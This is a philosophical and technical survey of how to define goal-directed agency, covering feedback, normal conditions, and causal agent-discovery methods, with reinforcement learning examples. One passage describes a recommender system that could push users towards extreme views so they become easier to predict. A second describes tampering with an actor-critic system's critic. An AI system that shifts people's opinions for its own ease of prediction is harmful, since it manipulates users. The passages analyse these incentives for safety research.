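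Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that Rosenblueth and Wiener's definitions covered far too much. They define behaviour as any change of an object relative to its surroundings, so a motionless object among moving ones is behaving. They don't define "correlation", which ordinarily covers any mutual relationship. Even the clock, their example of a machine without purpose, might then count as purposeful, because when its spring runs down, it stops at a definite moment relative to something, such as the arrival of the post. Rosenblueth and Wiener observed in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior* that there seemed to be little in their paper to which Taylor did not object.

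A torpedo guided by negative feedback measures how far it is pointing away from the target and turns to reduce the error. Rosenblueth and colleagues define the error as the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose", so an observer has to identify the goal before identifying the feedback.

Later philosophers tried to find the goal by experiment. R. B. Braithwaite, in *Teleological Explanation* (1947), emphasised plasticity, the ability to reach the same end in different circumstances. Ernest Nagel also required persistence, the ability to compensate for disturbances. Bedau's example is the system that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90% water. If the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how much water they remove and its muscles change how much they release.

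A marble in a bowl is just as plastic and persistent. It reaches the bottom from any starting point inside the bowl and returns there if someone nudges it. Nagel admitted that, without a further condition, nearly every process would count as goal-directed.

Failures cause the opposite problem. Suppose the torpedo's rudder jams, and it travels in a circle that it returns to after every wave. By the test of persistence, its goal is now to go in circles. Bedau points out that malfunctioning systems in general would count as directed at the wrong goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe patients with damage to the cerebellum who are plainly trying to drink, but whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass to their mouths, until the water spills. A definition could try to avoid this problem by saying that a system is directed at a goal if it reaches the goal *under normal conditions*.

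Let $R_G$ be the set of all conditions, internal and external, under which a system ends up in state $G$, and let $N$ be the normal conditions. The proposal is that the system has $G$ as a goal if

$$N \subseteq R_G$$

If we may choose any non-empty $N$, we can choose $N = R_G$. Every system is then directed at every state it could reach. The jammed torpedo is directed at going in circles, and also at the target, because it would hit the target by luck from some starting position. This is the same trick as fitting a utility function to a policy after seeing the policy. Requiring a variety of circumstances, as Braithwaite does, hardly helps, since the torpedo could hit the target by luck from more than one position.

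The definition is trivial if $N$ may include any conditions. We can exclude the jammed rudder by allowing only the proper conditions, but then we must explain why a free rudder is proper and a jammed one is not. The natural explanation is that the torpedo cannot steer to its target with a jammed rudder. This assumes that the target is the torpedo's goal, which is what we were trying to establish, so the definition becomes circular.

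Nagel's attempts to exclude the marble run into the same dilemma. Bedau works through several versions of his extra condition.

| Extra condition | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | Admits a pendulum on a rubber band that changes length with the temperature |
| At least two independent forces restore the system | Admits a steel pendulum hanging above a magnet |
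| The restoring forces are also coordinated | Excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood separately |
| The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring forces | Excludes most working goal-directed systems, because they balance the two |

*Attempts to separate goal-directed systems from pendulums and marbles*

A final version allows for a balance that the system itself brings about. Nagel's example is the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that controls the speed of a steam engine. If we unhook the governor, the spread of the arms no longer depends on the engine's speed, so the balance came from how someone had connected the parts and not from the laws of nature alone. Bedau replies that the marble meets this condition too, because it no longer returns to the bottom if we smash the bowl. In his wording, the balance must exist because of the variables' "role in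 goal-directed processes". That phrase could exclude the marble, but only for someone who already knows that its return to the bottom is not a goal-directed process.

We can define normal conditions without mentioning goals. We could count the most common conditions as normal, but most acorns never become oaks, and a thermostat may spend ten years in a box. We could also list the conditions in advance, as an engineer does when specifying that a thermostat must work between 5 and 35 degrees with the power on. That avoids both problems, but the marble will pass a similar test, and whether something counts as an agent now depends on who wrote the list.

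Natural selection gives a better answer for organisms. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), defines a trait's normal conditions as those in which its earlier instances did what led to their being copied. An acorn's normal conditions are then the rare ones in which earlier acorns grew into oaks. A trait's history also distinguishes its purpose from its side effects. Tugby, in *Teleology*, repeats Edward Feser's example of bear DNA, which makes bears furry and so makes them good mascots for football teams. Of these two effects, only the fur helped the bears' ancestors survive. A drawback is that an exact copy of a bear, formed by chance, would have no goals, because its traits would have no earlier instances.

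Appealing to the functions of parts helps less. Tugby argues that a part has a function because it contributes to a goal of the whole system. If so, explaining normal conditions as those in which the parts perform their functions relies on goals again. Tugby thinks that goals are real and cannot be reduced to anything else. Someone who holds this view can accept the circularity as a sign that goals are too basic to analyse further, but then needs another way to decide about the marble.

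### Solving for several words at once

Some circular definitions are harmless. The equations $x = 10 - y$ and $y = x - 4$ define each number in terms of the other, yet together they imply that $x$ is 7 and $y$ is 3. The equations $x = 10 - y$ and $y = 10 - x$ are also circular, but they don't determine either number, because the second only rearranges the first.

David Lewis, in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), showed how to define a group of new words together. We write down a theory that contains all the new words, replace each one with a variable, and claim that exactly one set of things makes the theory true. We then define each new word as the name of the thing in that set that its variable stands for. The definitions aren't circular because they use only words we already understood.

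We can try this on "agent", "perceives", "action" and "goal" with a small theory: an agent perceives its surroundings, what it perceives determines its actions, and its actions make its goal more likely. Replacing the four terms gives a description that contains no word for agency, of a system whose outputs depend on its inputs in a way that makes some state more likely.

The thermostat fits the definition, with temperature readings as inputs and a room near 20 degrees as the state. The marble also fits, because its position on the side of the bowl determines how it moves, and its movement makes it more likely to reach the bottom. The thermostat fits in more than one way, because switching the heater on makes both a warm room and a large fuel bill more likely, and either could be the state. Lewis required a unique solution and held that the new words name nothing if there are several.

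We can narrow down the solutions by adding claims to the theory, for instance that an agent can learn a new route to the same goal. Each added claim must connect the new words to something we can check independently. "Agents pursue their goals rationally" adds nothing if we can explain "rationally" only as the way agents pursue their goals.

The method helps more with revealed preference. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derives a person's beliefs and preferences together from a rich enough pattern of choices between gambles, so we don't have to know either in advance. But Savage's theory takes the choices as given, so we can't use it to determine whether the ball in the chute is choosing.

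### Starting from a base case

A definition can also use the term it defines without being viciously circular, if it includes a starting case that doesn't use the term. For example, a person's ancestors are her parents and the parents of any of her ancestors. The definition uses the word "ancestors", but we can start with her parents and work backwards.

This removes some of the trouble with the autonomy circle. Suppose an operator has to switch on a robot's camera before the robot can see anything. She needs nobody's help to see, so she is an agent, and the robot isn't one because it needs her help. We can decide every case this way as long as each chain of help ends in something that needs no help.

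A loop of helpers has no such end. If two robots have to switch on each other's cameras, we can consistently call either one an agent, as long as we say the other isn't. If three robots stand in a ring and each switches on the next one's camera, there is no consistent answer, counting only direct help. If we call the first robot an agent, the second isn't one, because an agent helps it. The third is then an agent, because no agent helps it. But the third helps the first, so the first isn't an agent, which contradicts the assumption.

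Requiring an agent to be independent of other agents can give absurd results even without loops. If being made by an agent counts as needing its help, then nobody whose parents were agents is an agent. Removing the circularity shows that the requirement itself was wrong.

A base case works better for normal conditions. Selection can determine the normal conditions for organisms, and designers' intentions can determine them for thermostats and torpedoes. A torpedo's target is then its goal because its designers meant the torpedo to hit it, and the designers have goals because of their evolutionary history. This account still needs an explanation of how selection leads to particular human intentions, but it doesn't require assuming that the torpedo is an agent.

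One reply in the discussion of abstractions takes the reasoner who forms hypotheses about the universe as the base case. Other agents are then the programs that the reasoner believes the universe is running and that score highly on a mathematical measure of agency. According to the reply, different reasoners in the same universe should be able to agree on which programs these are. This may be enough for a scientist asking whether a bacterium is an agent, but it leaves the original reasoner undefined.

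### Building an agent out of processes

Barandiaran and colleagues call their definition "generative" because it describes an organisation that would produce individuality, asymmetry and normativity, instead of just listing them. They claim that it isn't circular, since none of its terms presupposes agency. It starts from a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated from the rest. In a cell, for example, the membrane holds the chemical reactions together and the reactions repair the membrane. The network is an agent if it changes the constraints on its interaction with the environment in a way that helps maintain some of its processes.

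The loop in this definition runs between the membrane and the reactions, and a chemist can describe both without using the word "agent". The definition therefore avoids the circle through "action". It also avoids the regress of observers, because the network of dependencies determines what belongs to the system.

Cummins doubts that describing a mechanism achieves much, because one can specify a procedure exactly without showing that it corresponds to the phenomenon in question. This is a fair warning, but it concerns whether the definition is correct, not whether it is circular. Cummins gives flames as an example of something organised roughly as the definition describes without being an agent. A candle flame's heat melts the wax, the wax feeds the flame, and the melting changes how the flame interacts with the candle in a way that keeps it burning, so the flame seems to satisfy the definition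 as written. Barandiaran and colleagues say elsewhere in their paper that an agent must compensate for deviations from its norm, which a flame in a draught arguably doesn't do. They could add this requirement to the definition without making it circular.

Failure is a more serious problem for the definition. Suppose a bacterium swims towards a chemical that fits its receptors but cannot feed it. This looks like a clear example of an agent failing to meet its norm, which Barandiaran and colleagues insist must be possible. Yet their definition requires the change in the bacterium's interaction with its environment to help maintain the bacterium, and this change does not. We could require only that such changes usually help, but they never help a bacterium that spends its whole life in a dish of the useless chemical. We would then have to say that swimming towards chemicals that fit its receptors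 helps a bacterium under normal conditions, and explain "normal". Millikan's appeal to evolutionary history could explain it, but Barandiaran and colleagues wanted the norm to come from the bacterium's present organisation.

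## Does the verdict depend on which variables are in the model?

Kenton and colleagues test by experiment whether a system would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently, so they don't need an account of normal conditions. For the bacterium, we could make swimming towards the chemical harmful, give the bacterium a chance to find out, and see whether it stops. But any such experiment relies on a causal model whose variables someone has to choose.

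### Rules that respond to other rules

In a causal model, an intervention forces a variable to take some value without changing the rules for the other variables, as when someone picks up a mouse and puts it in a different square. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish what we can learn by observing, by intervening, and by imagining what would have happened otherwise. Orseau and colleagues' formula uses only observations, whereas Kenton and colleagues' test requires interventions.

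We learn nothing about the mouse's policy by putting the mouse in a different square, because doing so overrides the policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore give each ordinary variable a partner, its mechanism, which represents the rule the variable follows. The mechanism of the mouse's move is the mouse's policy, and the mechanism of the air temperature is the physical law that relates temperature to altitude and other causes.

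Causal modellers often assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were. For example, some countries are more mountainous than others, but the law relating temperature to altitude is the same in all of them. Agents violate this assumption, because a good policy depends on how the rest of the world works. To find agents, Kenton and colleagues look for mechanisms that respond to changes in other mechanisms.

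### A mouse on ice

A mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row and aims left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it aimed for with probability $p = 0.75$ and on the other side the rest of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

Aiming right works if the mouse keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

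$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

Aiming left works the other 30% of the time. If we move the cheese so that $q = 0.1$, aiming right works $0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 30\%$ of the time and aiming left works 70% of the time, so a mouse that adapts will switch to aiming left. It will also switch if we leave the cheese alone and make the ice so slippery that $p = 0.25$. If we change both, aiming right is best again.

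The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese. We can find out which it cares about for its own sake by cutting the connection between them. Suppose we hand out cheese by coin toss, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to care about the ice, and its policy stops responding to $p$. So its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Nothing in the model depends on whether the mouse gets the cheese, so there is no further connection to cut, and the cheese is the goal.

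Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into a procedure for any set of variables:

1. For each pair of variables, hold all the others fixed, vary one of the pair and see whether the other changes. If it does, draw an arrow.
2. For each arrow from the mechanism of $W$ to the mechanism of $V$, check that $V$'s mechanism still responds when $W$ has no effect on anything else, and that it stops responding when $V$ has no effect on anything else.
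3. If the arrow passes both checks, label $V$ a decision and $W$ a utility. Decisions and utilities that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The check on $V$'s effects excludes things that change for no further purpose. A cushion gradually takes the shape of whoever usually sits on it, which makes it more comfortable for that person. But it would take that shape even if the shape didn't affect comfort, so the procedure doesn't label the shape a decision.

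Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure labels every variable correctly under five assumptions. The first two are that every agent maximises expected utility whatever the experimenter changes, and that it breaks ties in a fixed order, so it never changes its policy without a reason. The third is that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. The fourth is that each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent. The fifth is that only the mechanisms of decisions respond in the way the second step tests for.

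This last assumption, that only agents adapt for the sake of consequences, comes close to the definition itself. The theorem therefore shows that the experiments can find whatever fits the definition, but leaves open whether everything that fits is an agent. The procedure can still find decisions when some of the five assumptions fail, for example when a mouse adapts imperfectly, but it may then also mislabel other variables as decisions.

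### Does the mouse have to be aware of the change?

The mouse can adapt only if it finds out that the cheese has moved. Kenton and colleagues say it must be "aware" of the change. If only agents can be aware of anything, this requirement makes the definition circular.

They avoid the word by using repeated trials. The experimenter puts the mouse in the same three squares many times, and the mouse can adapt its policy after each round. To change a mechanism, she moves the cheese in every round. To measure the policy, she waits until the mouse's behaviour has settled and then records many rounds. To intervene on an ordinary variable, she then changes a single round, which gives the mouse no time to learn. She can follow these instructions without knowing whether the mouse is an agent or is aware of anything.

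They also show how an arrow between mechanisms can arise from ordinary causes. A program repeatedly chooses between the arms of a slot machine. Its policy in the second round depends on which arm it pulled in the first and how much it won, and its winnings depend on the machine's payout rule. If we leave the first round's choice and winnings out of the model, the model has a direct arrow from the payout rule to the second-round policy. We can then merge the two rounds' policies into one variable and their payout rules into another, and the arrow between them summarises what the program learned.

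Repeated trials remove the circularity when the mouse adapts, because its behaviour shows that it has learned of the change. When the mouse doesn't adapt, we can't tell whether it isn't an agent or never got the information. For example, if it received its cheese an hour later in another cage, it might never connect the cheese with its choice. Kenton and colleagues note that we can tell humans about a change in words, but this won't work on a mouse. To choose a better way of informing an unfamiliar system, the experimenter has to know what it can perceive and learn from, which is part of what she wanted to find out. The problem of normal conditions therefore returns, but only for systems that fail the test.

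The modeller also has some freedom in deciding what counts as a mechanism because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, the variables have to be labelled by hand. Suppose a sign shows the mouse which side the cheese is probably on, and the mouse always follows the sign. If the modeller leaves the sign out of the model, moving the cheese changes how often the mouse goes right, so its policy appears to adapt and it counts as an agent. If she includes the sign as an ordinary variable, the mouse's policy is "follow the sign" wherever the cheese is. It would then count as an agent only if it stopped following the sign when the sign became misleading, which this mouse doesn't do.

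Ryan Carey, commenting on Kenton and colleagues' announcement of their paper, wrote that the definition works well on models that divide neatly into ordinary variables and mechanisms. The sign shows that the same facts can sometimes be divided in more than one way.

### Leaving variables out

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on which variables are in the model, and they call a choice of variables a frame. If the model omits the true utility, the procedure labels that utility's direct causes as utilities, and if the model omits the true decision, the procedure labels that decision's direct effects as decisions.

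In their example, a designer draws a blueprint, a workshop builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's reading is correct or incorrect. If a different temperature scale were adopted, the designer would draw a different blueprint, so the blueprint is a decision and the correct reading is the utility. A second modeller leaves out the blueprint and observes that the workshop builds a different thermometer when the scale changes, so for her the thermometer is the decision. A third leaves out the reading and observes that the designer changes the blueprint to get a particular kind of thermometer, so the thermometer is now the utility.

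The same thing happens with the mouse on the ice.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |
| Aim, position, finding the cheese | Aim | Finding the cheese |
| Position, finding the cheese | Position | Finding the cheese |
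| Aim, position | Aim | Position |
| Aim, finding the cheese | Aim | Finding the cheese |
| Position | None | None |

*How the labels change when the modeller leaves variables out*

Kenton and colleagues argue that the three accounts of the thermometer don't contradict each other, because the thermometer's mechanism isn't the same in every model. In the full model, it is the way the workshop turns blueprints into thermometers. In the model without the blueprint, it is the probability that each kind of thermometer gets built, and someone did decide which kind to build.

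This defence works less well for the mouse. The model that contains only its aim and its position implies that the mouse wants to be on the right. That predicts its behaviour while the cheese is on the right, but if the cheese moves to the left, the mouse will go left. Leaving out the decision matters less. The model then implies that the mouse chooses where it ends up, which leaves out the effect of the ice but still gets the goal right.

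MacDermott and colleagues' measure has a related weakness. A system's score may be misleadingly low if the modeller leaves out the variable the system aims at, and the score can also depend on whether a variable has two values or many. They recommend treating the score as the evidence that the chosen variables provide, so a low score need not mean that the system has no goal.

In 2022, Kenton and colleagues described their algorithm as a way of discovering agents from data. The abstract of the 2023 journal version, reprinted as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, more cautiously describes discovering "the presence of agents", "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". In a forum comment, Kenton suggested merging variables if the computation becomes too large. He had no results about this, but expected that merging would not change whether the model contains any agents.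 That can't be true of every merger, because merging all the variables into one leaves a model with no arrows and so no agents.

### Choosing the variables

Kenton and colleagues advise a modeller to include the aspects of the world that she is concerned with, either because an agent might use them to influence something or because they might be valuable in themselves. She should know how to measure and change each variable and its mechanism. The possible values of each variable should cover every case without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another.

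Most of this is good practice for any causal model, and all three models of the thermometer follow it. It can rule out badly formed models, but it doesn't help us choose among well-formed ones that lead to different verdicts. The advice about what to include is most useful to someone who already suspects there is an agent and has some idea of its goal.

Utility variables can also violate the requirement of logical independence. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, imagine one agent who wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another who wants as few as possible. If each agent's utility is a variable, the value of one restricts the value of the other by logic rather than causation. They therefore treat a utility as a function of the ordinary variables, such as the number of bicycles, and not as a variable in the model.

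Kenton and colleagues also advise modellers to be clear about which variables are mechanisms. Their example is a recommender system, which might push users towards extreme views because such users are easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicted, instead of for actual clicks. In a diagram with only ordinary variables, the system cannot gain anything by changing the user's opinions.

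However, developers commonly build such a model from the clicks of past users. If people started to react differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the system's policy. The system is then adapting to how its recommendations change people's opinions, which the proposal was supposed to prevent. The problem may not arise if the developers obtain the predictions in a way that doesn't depend on how people react. The ordinary diagram is the same in both cases, and only a diagram that includes the mechanisms shows the difference.

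Kenton and colleagues say less about how finely to divide a system, and warn only that the choice may affect whether the procedure finds agents. The choice can also affect how many agents the procedure finds.

### One agent or two

Some reinforcement learning systems have a critic, which predicts the reward for each action, and an actor, which takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The action affects the state of the world, which determines the actual reward. In Kenton and colleagues' model, the actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the action taken, and the critic's utility increases as this prediction gets closer to the actual reward. Neither part has the reward itself as its utility.

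The procedure finds two agents in this model. If we change how actions affect the state but hold the critic's predictions fixed, the actor's policy stays the same, because it depends only on those predictions. The critic's predictions respond to the change when they are not held fixed. In a coarser model that leaves out the critic and the actor's and critic's utilities, the procedure finds one agent, whose utility is the reward.

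The choice matters for safety because researchers use these diagrams to work out what a system has an incentive to influence. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised doubts about the method because one natural diagram of the system shows the critic as its only agent. In that diagram, the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, which is wrong. The procedure rules out that diagram because it identifies a decision by the actor as well. The coarse model gives the intuitively right answer about incentives.

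Jørgensen and colleagues note that Kenton and colleagues gave no argument for the coarse model, and provide one. They call a coarse model an abstraction of a finer one if the two give the same probabilities for everything in the coarse model, both when we leave the system alone and when we make any change that can be translated into the coarse model.

For example, suppose that action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.8 and action 0 leads there with probability 0.2. The chance of a reward is 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 0. An accurate critic predicts $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$ for action 1 and 0.26 for action 0, so the actor takes action 1. A single agent that maximised reward would do the same. If we swap the rewards of the two states, both models predict action 0. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the models agree for all values of these probabilities.

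The proof assumes that the critic always predicts correctly, and it covers only changes that the coarse model can represent. If someone tampers with the critic so that it overrates action 0, the actor takes action 0 and the system no longer maximises reward. The coarse model cannot represent this tampering because it doesn't contain the critic. "One agent that pursues reward" is therefore a correct description as long as nobody interferes with the critic.

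In an assistance game, a human and a robot share a utility. The human knows what she wants, and the robot can learn about it only from what she does. Kenton and colleagues regard these as two agents, but their procedure assigns all the decisions to one, because it assumes that decisions connected by the same utility belong to a single agent. They hope a future version could separate the two by checking whether their policies depend on each other in a loop.

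When the same assumption fails, the procedure can also miss an agent. Suppose Ann's choice affects only Ben's payoff, while Ben's choice affects both payoffs. Ann can still influence her own payoff, because Ben will adapt his policy to hers. But the procedure ignores this kind of influence, so it treats Ann's choice and her payoff as matters of chance and identifies only Ben as an agent.

It isn't obvious that merging the human and the robot is a mistake when merging the actor and the critic is not. Jørgensen and colleagues' criterion can help distinguish the cases. Two players who share a payoff each choose 0 or 1. They get 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they choose differently. If each player makes the best choice given what the other does, they can get stuck both choosing 0, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent controlling both choices would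 always pick 1 for both. The one-agent model therefore makes different predictions, so by this criterion it is not an abstraction of the two-player model.

If each player instead assumes that the other will respond to her choice, both choose 1, and the one-agent model is correct. So whether two agents with a shared goal count as one also depends on how each takes the other into account. Kenton and colleagues' procedure does not account for this when it groups decisions by utility.

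### Which simplifications are safe?

Jørgensen and colleagues also ask when a coarse model can contain an agent that the finer model doesn't. They prove that a variable in the coarse model is not a "non-trivial agent" if none of the mechanisms that make it up responds to any other mechanism and if the coarse model preserves every distinction between the values of the variable's direct causes.

A street lamp illustrates why the second condition is needed. The lamp is always on when it is dark and off at dusk and in daylight. A modeller records the light only as "dim" (dark or dusk) or "bright". Suppose 90% of the dim readings in winter are taken in the dark, but only 50% of those in summer are. In her model, the lamp is on in dim light 90% of the time in winter and 50% in summer. Its policy appears to adapt to the seasons only because she merged dark with dusk.

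The theorem is weaker than it sounds, however, because "non-trivial agent" is a broad category. Jørgensen and colleagues use the term for a variable whose policy is always rational for some utility function and differs between at least two circumstances. They added the second requirement because a constant utility function would otherwise make every variable an agent, but it excludes only variables whose policy never changes. The cushion is still a non-trivial agent, since its shape adapts to its usual sitter and any adaptation is optimal under a constant utility function. Kenton and colleagues exclude the cushion by checking whether it would still adapt if its shape had no effects.

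For groups that only roughly resemble a single agent, Jørgensen and colleagues measure how well the coarse model predicts. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each with their own preferences about pollution. Each country sets its pollution level by vote. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in each country's preferences. They then predicted pollution by treating each country as one agent, and compared the errors with those of a prediction that assumed nothing had changed.

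| Voting rule | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Payments that make it worthwhile to report preferences honestly | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 88.6% |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | −9.3% |

*How much it helps to treat each country as a single agent*

With honest reports, the country maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities, which has the same mathematical form as one citizen's utility. This makes the abstraction exact, so the remaining error comes from training. Median voting doesn't guarantee an exact abstraction, so its result is more informative.

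The random rule is harder to interpret. Assuming no change already produced nearly four times as much error as under the other rules, because no fixed prediction can anticipate which citizen will be chosen. Yet in every round each country does exactly what one person wants. It is not a single agent across rounds, because it pursues a different person's goals each time.

These scores also depend on which changes Jørgensen and colleagues simulated. They only reduced the citizens' desire for pollution, within a fixed range. A country that behaves like one agent when its citizens' preferences shift a little might not do so after a larger shift or a change in the voting rule. Jørgensen and colleagues place almost no restrictions on how changes in one model translate into changes in the other, and say that any further restrictions must come from the context, not from the definition.

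## Does the verdict depend on the agent–environment boundary and the time scale?

Two modellers who agree on every variable can still disagree about which variables belong to the agent and how long to watch them. The physicist Niels Bohr described a person for whom a stick works like an extension of her hand when she taps her way across a dark room with it, but is an object in her surroundings when she holds it up to see whether it is straight. Abel and colleagues cite this example in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, along with Anna Harutyunyan's observation that both boundaries are plausible.

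The person, the stick and the room do the same things wherever we draw the line between agent and environment. Reinforcement learning is a good place to test whether the choice still matters, because its theory exactly defines an agent's prospects, its errors and its best policy.

### A video game with a shrinking step

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) describes a program that learns to play a video game. The game produces a high-resolution image, a preprocessing step shrinks it, and a neural network uses the small image to estimate how much reward each action will bring. We can count the shrinking step as part of the game or as part of the player. The images, moves and scores are the same either way, but the correct estimates may differ. If two large images with different expected rewards shrink to the same small one, each has its own correct value when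 the shrinking step is part of the player, but only their average is correct when it is part of the game.

His smallest example has two situations, A and B, which come up equally often, and one possible action. The action yields 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can represent only a single estimate for both situations, which is 0.5. If A and B are separate inputs, this estimate is off by 0.5 every time, so its mean squared error is 0.25. If the environment includes a step that erases the difference between A and B, there is only one situation, in which the action yields 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 0.5 is exactly right. The learner does the same calculations on the same data in both cases.

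Researchers use this error to prove guarantees about how well a learned policy will do, such as

$$v \ge v^* - 2\sqrt{C(\epsilon + \epsilon_{\text{approx}})}$$

Here $v$ is the expected reward of the learned policy, $v^*$ is the highest possible expected reward, and $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the squared error of the best estimate the learner can represent. $C$ is larger when the data cover some actions poorly, and $\epsilon$ is the error from fitting the data imperfectly. With one action and a perfect fit, $C = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0$. The formula then guarantees a reward of at least $0.5 - 2\sqrt{0.25} = -0.5$ if A and B are separate, and at least 0.5 if they are not. The policy earns 0.5 in both cases because only one action is available.

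### Knowing how the coin will land

Computer games get their random events from a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose internal state determines every later "random" number. Jiang also considers a boundary that makes this state part of the situation a player could respond to, which leaves nothing in the game random.

Suppose a player earns a point for each correct call of a simulated coin toss, and always calls heads. If the situation excludes the state of the random number generator, no policy can average more than 0.5 points per toss, so the player is optimal. If the situation includes that state, the best policy is right every time, and the player is far from optimal. A definition that counted a system as an agent only if it maximised its expected score would therefore count the player as an agent in the first case but not in the second.

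Jiang shows that this can also matter when one system learns by imitating another. In a version of his example adapted to coins, a player chooses between a fair coin and one that lands heads 90% of the time, then calls the toss. A beginner who can't see the result in advance should choose the biased coin and call heads. An expert who can see it wins every time with either coin, so has no reason to prefer the biased one. Watching the expert may therefore teach the beginner nothing about which coin to choose.

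Jiang lists the value of each situation, the optimal policy, the reward it earns and the Bellman error among the quantities that depend on the boundary. The Bellman error is the gap between a situation's estimated value and the reward there plus the discounted estimate for the next situation. The expected reward of a given policy from the start of the game does not depend on the boundary. We can measure it by playing many games and averaging the scores, without deciding where the boundary lies.

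### What Proposition 10 says

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* cites Jiang's Proposition 10 for these results, but they come from another part of his paper. Proposition 10 concerns realizability, the common assumption that the functions a learner can represent include the correct one. It shows that, for some finite set of functions and some margin of error, any algorithm that checks this assumption from a fixed-size sample, however large, has cases where it does not do appreciably better than guessing.

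In the proof, the learner can predict only 0.5, and an adversary secretly chooses between two ways of labelling the inputs. One is to toss a coin each time an input appears, which makes 0.5 the correct prediction. The other is to toss a coin once for each input beforehand and keep that label, so the correct prediction is always 0 or 1 and the learner's squared error is 0.25. The data look the same under both methods until some input appears twice. With 100 examples and a billion equally likely inputs, the chance that any input repeats is about 1 in 200,000.

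An experimenter who could return to the same input would soon find out whether its label is permanent, because a permanent label never changes. But what counts as the same input depends on the boundary. Jiang points out that we can reset a game by restoring the computer's entire memory, or by replaying the same observations and moves from the beginning. A coin toss in the game has the same result after the memory is restored, but may have a different result after a replay. Anyone who tests a system for agency by repeating "the same" trial has to make a similar choice.

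### Removing the dependence

Jiang solves this by referring to situations only through the numbers that the learner's own functions assign to them, averaged over data that running the learner's policies could produce. Each data point gets the same number wherever we draw the boundary, so these averages don't change. For a one-step problem like the one with A and B, his analysis requires a function whose average matches the average reward. The estimate of 0.5 meets this requirement, and the analysis guarantees a reward of 0.5 under both boundaries.

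Matching averages is not enough. Suppose A and B both give a reward of 0.5, and the learner can represent only two pairs of estimates: 1 for A and 0 for B, or 0.6 for both. The first pair has the correct average, but its squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.01 for the second, so an algorithm that minimises squared error will choose the second. Jiang therefore also requires that minimising squared error will find the valid function.

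The drawback is that the analysis no longer gives the true value of each situation, and it compares the learner only with a policy that the learner's own functions can express. Jiang doesn't recommend abandoning boundary-dependent analyses, whose stronger assumptions make the mathematics easier.

A definition of agency could likewise judge a system against what it could have done with its information and abilities. The player who always says heads then does as well as possible, whichever side of the boundary the generator is on. Everitt and colleagues similarly divide a language model's performance by the best performance its abilities allow. But this approach requires us to specify the learner and its functions first, so we can't use it to decide whether the stick is part of the person.

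### Finding a boundary in the statistics

Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s as a tool for statistical inference. The Markov blanket of a set of variables $Z$ is the smallest set $B$ such that, once we know $B$, the remaining variables $S$ provide no further information about $Z$:

$$Z \perp S \mid B$$

*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) restates the rule that, in a causal graph without loops, the Markov blanket of $Z$ consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

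The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others use Markov blankets to describe an organism's boundary. The blanket contains sensory states, through which the surroundings affect the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the surroundings (*Markov Blankets in the Brain*, 2020). If this works, the boundary comes from the system rather than an observer, as Barandiaran and colleagues want.

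The thermostat shows how much the result depends on the graph. Suppose its switch responds to a temperature reading but occasionally sticks, and the heater works only if the switch is on and there is mains power. The switch's blanket then contains the reading, the heater and the mains power. Mains power is included because, if we find the heater off, we need to know whether a power cut explains it before drawing any conclusion about the switch. If a modeller leaves out the reading and connects the room's temperature directly to the switch, the room's temperature joins the blanket, even though the thermostat itself hasn't changed.

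Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues raise an objection of this kind in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be the real boundaries of things. According to *The empire strikes back* (2021), a reply to their paper, they think that Friston blankets owe their credibility to Pearl blankets. The mathematics of conditional independence in a model is uncontroversial, but it doesn't show that the model's blanket is the edge of an organism.

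*The empire strikes back* responds that the two are the same construct in different mathematical settings, one for static inference and the other for random processes that unfold over time. It adds that one can treat the whole theory as a modelling tool. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that the distinction is helpful and that it is dangerous to use the instrumental interpretation to support claims about what exists.

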